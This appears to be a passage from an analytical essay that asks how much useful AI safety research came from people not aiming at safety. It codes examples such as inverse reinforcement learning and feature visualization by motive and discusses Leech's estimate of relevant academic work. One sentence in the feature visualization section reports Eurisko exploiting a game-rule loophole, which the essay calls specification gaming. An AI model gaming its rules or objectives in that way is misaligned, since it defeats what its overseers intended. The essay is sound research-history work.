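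Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2000 and 2016 papers, and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote the 2004 and 2016 papers. A coder can't tell which motive applies from their names or from the name of the technique. Russell's later concern is well documented. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he was working on how a machine could acquire an approximation of human values, and named inverse reinforcement learning as one answer. That supports an M for private motive in 2016, but it doesn't show what he had in mind in 2000.

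Leech also treated this work inconsistently. Leech left the Center for Human-Compatible AI out of the count of ordinary academics because it was so closely tied to safety. But the 2016 in Leech's list probably refers to the cooperative version, in which case one of the examples of outside work includes research that the center supported.

### Whose feature visualization?

Feature visualization also needs splitting, as one published label shows. The forum post *Unintentional AI safety research* proposed systematically searching technical papers for findings that would help with safety, in research "not explicitly conducted as AI safety research". Its oldest examples long predate the use of "AI safety" as the name of a field. In 1981 and 1982, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won a national championship in a role-playing game by exploiting a loophole in the rules, a behavior safety researchers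 now call specification gaming.

The post includes feature visualization among its examples, but it cites a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal rather than anything by Olah. The post calls the discovery a proof of concept for mechanistic interpretability and credits "safety-minded people" with later findings about language models, citing papers from 2021 to 2023. This is a reasonable way to divide the history, but it skips the years that are hard to classify, assigning no label to DeepDream in 2015 or to "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" in 2018.

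For adversarial examples, the post cites Szegedy and colleagues, which agrees with the code given here for stated motive. The post's definition depends on what researchers did explicitly, so its labels are evidence about published purposes, not private ones.

Splitting the two mixed entries by date replaces them with five:

| Entry | Stated motive | Private motive | Institutional motive | Counterfactual test | Broad safety |
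|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning for driving and similar tasks (2004) | U | ? | ? | U | U |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | M | M | M | A | M |
| Feature visualization at Montreal (2009) | U | ? | ? | U | U |
| DeepDream (2015) | U | A | ? | U | U |
| "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) | A | M | ? | A | M |

The 2009 code for stated motive relies on the post's label. DeepDream gets an A for private motive because Olah's account suggests curiosity, but Mordvintsev, whose aims are unknown, found the first results. The 2018 article gets an A for stated motive because its authors hoped for aligned AI systems but didn't mention catastrophe.

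Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gets an A on the counterfactual test, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plainly had a safety motive. They describe a 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues, in which an assistant helps someone whose goal it can't see, as a special case of their own. Fern's model suggests that researchers who only wanted helpful machines might have reached a similar idea.

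| Rule | Range with 14 entries | Range with 17 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | 50% to 100% | 59% to 94% |
| Private motive | 0% to 100% | 0% to 88% |
| Institutional motive | 7% to 100% | 6% to 94% |
| Counterfactual test | 57% to 100% | 59% to 100% |
| Broad safety | 21% to 86% | 35% to 76% |

All five ranges became narrower, but none came close to a single figure. Splitting an entry helps most when the evidence was mixed only because the entry covered too much, and it doesn't help when nobody has documented the entry.

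A coder can also split entries too finely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite three other well-known methods of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2006, 2007 and 2008. If each had its own entry and none had a stated safety motive, the lowest share under stated motive would rise from 59% to 65% without any new evidence about motives. A sensible rule is to split an entry when the purpose or idea changes, but not when researchers only improved the method.

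Adding entries from inside the safety community has a larger effect. Leech names five pieces of work from there that seemed at least as important as the academic examples:

- Comprehensive AI Services, a picture of advanced AI as many separate services instead of a single agent
- research on mesa-optimisers, trained models that pursue goals of their own
- debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge
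- quantilizers, agents that choose at random from among their better options instead of always taking the best
- a discussion of value learning by Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah

With these five coded M, the range under stated motive falls from 59%–94% to 45%–73%. Estimating what share of useful safety research was unforeseen would require a list compiled without regard to who did the work. Leech never meant to compile such a list, and described the nine examples as things "I happened across".

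### If Olah did have a safety motive

People cite cases like feature visualization to argue that research by people who aren't aiming at safety is useful for safety, and that researchers don't need a theory of impact before they start.

Suppose new evidence showed that Olah was already worried about advanced AI when he worked on DeepDream in 2015. His part in that research would no longer support the claim about people who weren't aiming at safety, but it could still support the claim about theories of impact, which depends on what he could have told a funder at the time. In 2015 he and his colleagues offered only a way to check what a network had learned. They published an account of how interpretability might make AI safer three years later. A funder who required a convincing explanation of how DeepDream's images could lead to safer advanced AI might well have declined to fund the work.

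The discovery would even strengthen the case against requiring a theory in one respect, because people who apply to safety funders usually care about safety already. A researcher who cared about safety but couldn't yet explain how the work would help is more like those applicants than someone who had never thought about safety.

This argument has limits. Olah might have produced a decent theory in 2015 if anyone had asked, since checking what a network has learned is close to auditing it. By the time he and his colleagues did much of their best-known work on circuits inside networks, they had one. The case therefore supports leniency in the first few years of a topic more than permanent leniency.

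| Case | Supports research without a safety motive? | Supports starting without a theory of impact? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDream, if curiosity was the only motive | Yes | Yes |
| DeepDream, if Olah had a private safety motive | No, as far as Olah is concerned | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | No | No, because its authors explained at the start how it would help |
| Machine unlearning | Yes, for narrow safety | Only in part, because its authors explained how it would protect privacy and security |

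Unlearning is an example of how a U can mislead. Cao and Yang had a specific problem and explained clearly how their method would solve it. A funder who required a theory of how the work would help prevent catastrophe would have rejected them, but one who required a theory of how it would help prevent any serious harm would have been satisfied. Because they were working towards a specific goal, their success is poor evidence for letting researchers follow their curiosity.

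Of the ten entries coded U for stated motive after splitting, only about five were mainly attempts to understand something: adversarial examples, adversarial training, mediation analysis, DeepDream and, judging by its title, the 2009 report on visualization. AIXI and Gödel machines bring the total to seven if a formal theory of intelligence counts as basic science, though both authors were also trying to solve the problem of building AI. The other three had practical aims. Roughly 29% to 41% of the 17 entries were therefore motivated mainly by curiosity, well below the 59% that lack a stated safety motive.

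### From a list to a success rate

Like the studies of medicine and weapons, this list starts from successes, so it can't show a success rate under any coding rule. Suppose 100 safety-motivated projects produce 10 useful results, and 10,000 other projects produce 30. Three-quarters of the useful results would be unforeseen payoffs, but a safety-motivated project would be more than 30 times as likely to succeed, which is the comparison a funder needs when choosing between projects.

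The systematic search proposed in "Unintentional AI safety research" could supply it if the searchers also recorded the papers in which they found nothing. The post expressed doubt that language models could understand research well enough to help. This is less of an obstacle now, and Claude has since read almost 4,000 safety papers for Corm's database. Agreeing on what counts as useful would be harder.

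Leech approached the problem from the other direction, by estimating how many academics do relevant work. The share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety, SR, is

SR = C·CS·SL + S·SL,

where

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety
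- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety

The two terms correspond roughly to two coding rules. C·CS·SL covers people who were trying to make AI more capable, so any safety benefit from their work is unforeseen even under a broad definition of a safety motive. S·SL covers people who wanted to prevent present-day harms, so the benefit is unforeseen only under a narrow definition.

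Take some illustrative values, which are not Leech's: C = 90%, S = 2%, CS = 5% and SL = 10%. Then

SR = (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.0045 + 0.0020 = 0.0065.

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so these values give 546 to 670 people doing relevant work. About 69% of them come from capabilities research.

Leech then assumed, for the sake of argument, that a unit of this adjacent work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem. That leaves the equivalent of 109 to 134 people. For comparison, Leech cites an annual review that covered about 110 researchers, mostly in or near the safety community, who published in 2019. With these values the two groups contribute about equally, which fits Leech's conclusion that the academic contribution was of at least the same order of magnitude.

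Other values that are just as easy to defend give very different answers:

| Illustrative values | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 546 to 670 | 109 to 134 |
| SL = 1% instead of 10% | 55 to 67 | 11 to 13 |
| CS = 20% instead of 5% | 1,680 to 2,060 | 336 to 412 |

SL multiplies both terms, so the whole estimate scales with it. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the relevance of mainstream work would be close to zero. To keep the estimate low, Leech deliberately left out research in industry and some benefits of academia, such as experienced supervisors and influence on policy.

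### How much does it matter whether people are trying?

The best-known reply came from a commenter another reader called Buck, evidently the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will seldom help much with the core problems. He guessed that the safety community does about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and said this implied a discount much larger than 80%.

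Whether it does depends on how many relevant academics there are. Let *E* be the number of people in the safety community, *N* the number of relevant academics, and *w* the value of an academic's work relative to theirs. If academics contribute 30% of the value, then

*wN* / (*E* + *wN*) = 0.3, so *w* = (3/7) × *E*/*N*.

With *E* = 110 and *N* between 546 and 670, *w* is between 0.07 and 0.09, a discount of 91% to 93%. If *N* were about 236, Shlegeris's 70% would imply the same 80% discount as Leech's. With fewer academics, it would imply a smaller one.

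Leech and Shlegeris are closer than the argument over the discount suggests. On the illustrative values, Leech's discount gives academics 50% to 55% of the total value, and Shlegeris gives them 30%. So even Shlegeris credits people outside the safety community with a substantial part of the progress. Some of those people may have had a safety motive, though, because Leech sorted researchers by community and field, not by motive.

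If 84,000 to 103,000 academics produced 30% of the value and 110 specialists produced 70%, the average specialist produced roughly 1,800 to 2,200 times as much as the average academic. If each group produced half, the average specialist would still have produced about 760 to 940 times as much. These ratios exaggerate the difference between a funder's options, because nobody proposes to fund academics at random. They do show that academics outside the field can produce a lot of value in total even if their success rate is tiny.

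Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful a person's work on a relevant topic would be if they didn't know that AI might threaten human survival. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Between those two losses there is a 45-fold difference in the value that remains, so the 546 to 670 academics would be equivalent to either 491 to 603 specialists or 11 to 13. Coding a longer list more carefully would not narrow this range, because a motive code records whether someone was aiming at safety, not how much that aim improved the result.

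Vojta also concluded that if the loss is large, it is a reason to persuade academics to care about the problem rather than ignore them. Neither camp in the later dispute would have been comfortable with this conclusion.

Other readers doubted that a single discount could apply to every kind of research. One expected progress on fundamental mathematical or philosophical questions to come by chance from people with academic freedom, but thought only the engineers of an actual system could make it safe. This reader remarked that the Wright brothers could have said little about the safety of a modern jet. AIXI and Gödel machines fit the prediction about fundamental questions, since both are abstract theories from outside the safety community. Leech's formula counts only the benefit to safety, but another reader argued that mainstream research tends to speed up capabilities at least as much, so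 a real benefit to safety could come with a greater harm.

Shlegeris also noticed that Leech had found nine academic contributions in two decades but named two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were not a systematic count, and found it hopeful that someone with shallow knowledge of AI could think of so many. Leech later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and asked for any measure of progress on the real problem that could replace headcounts.
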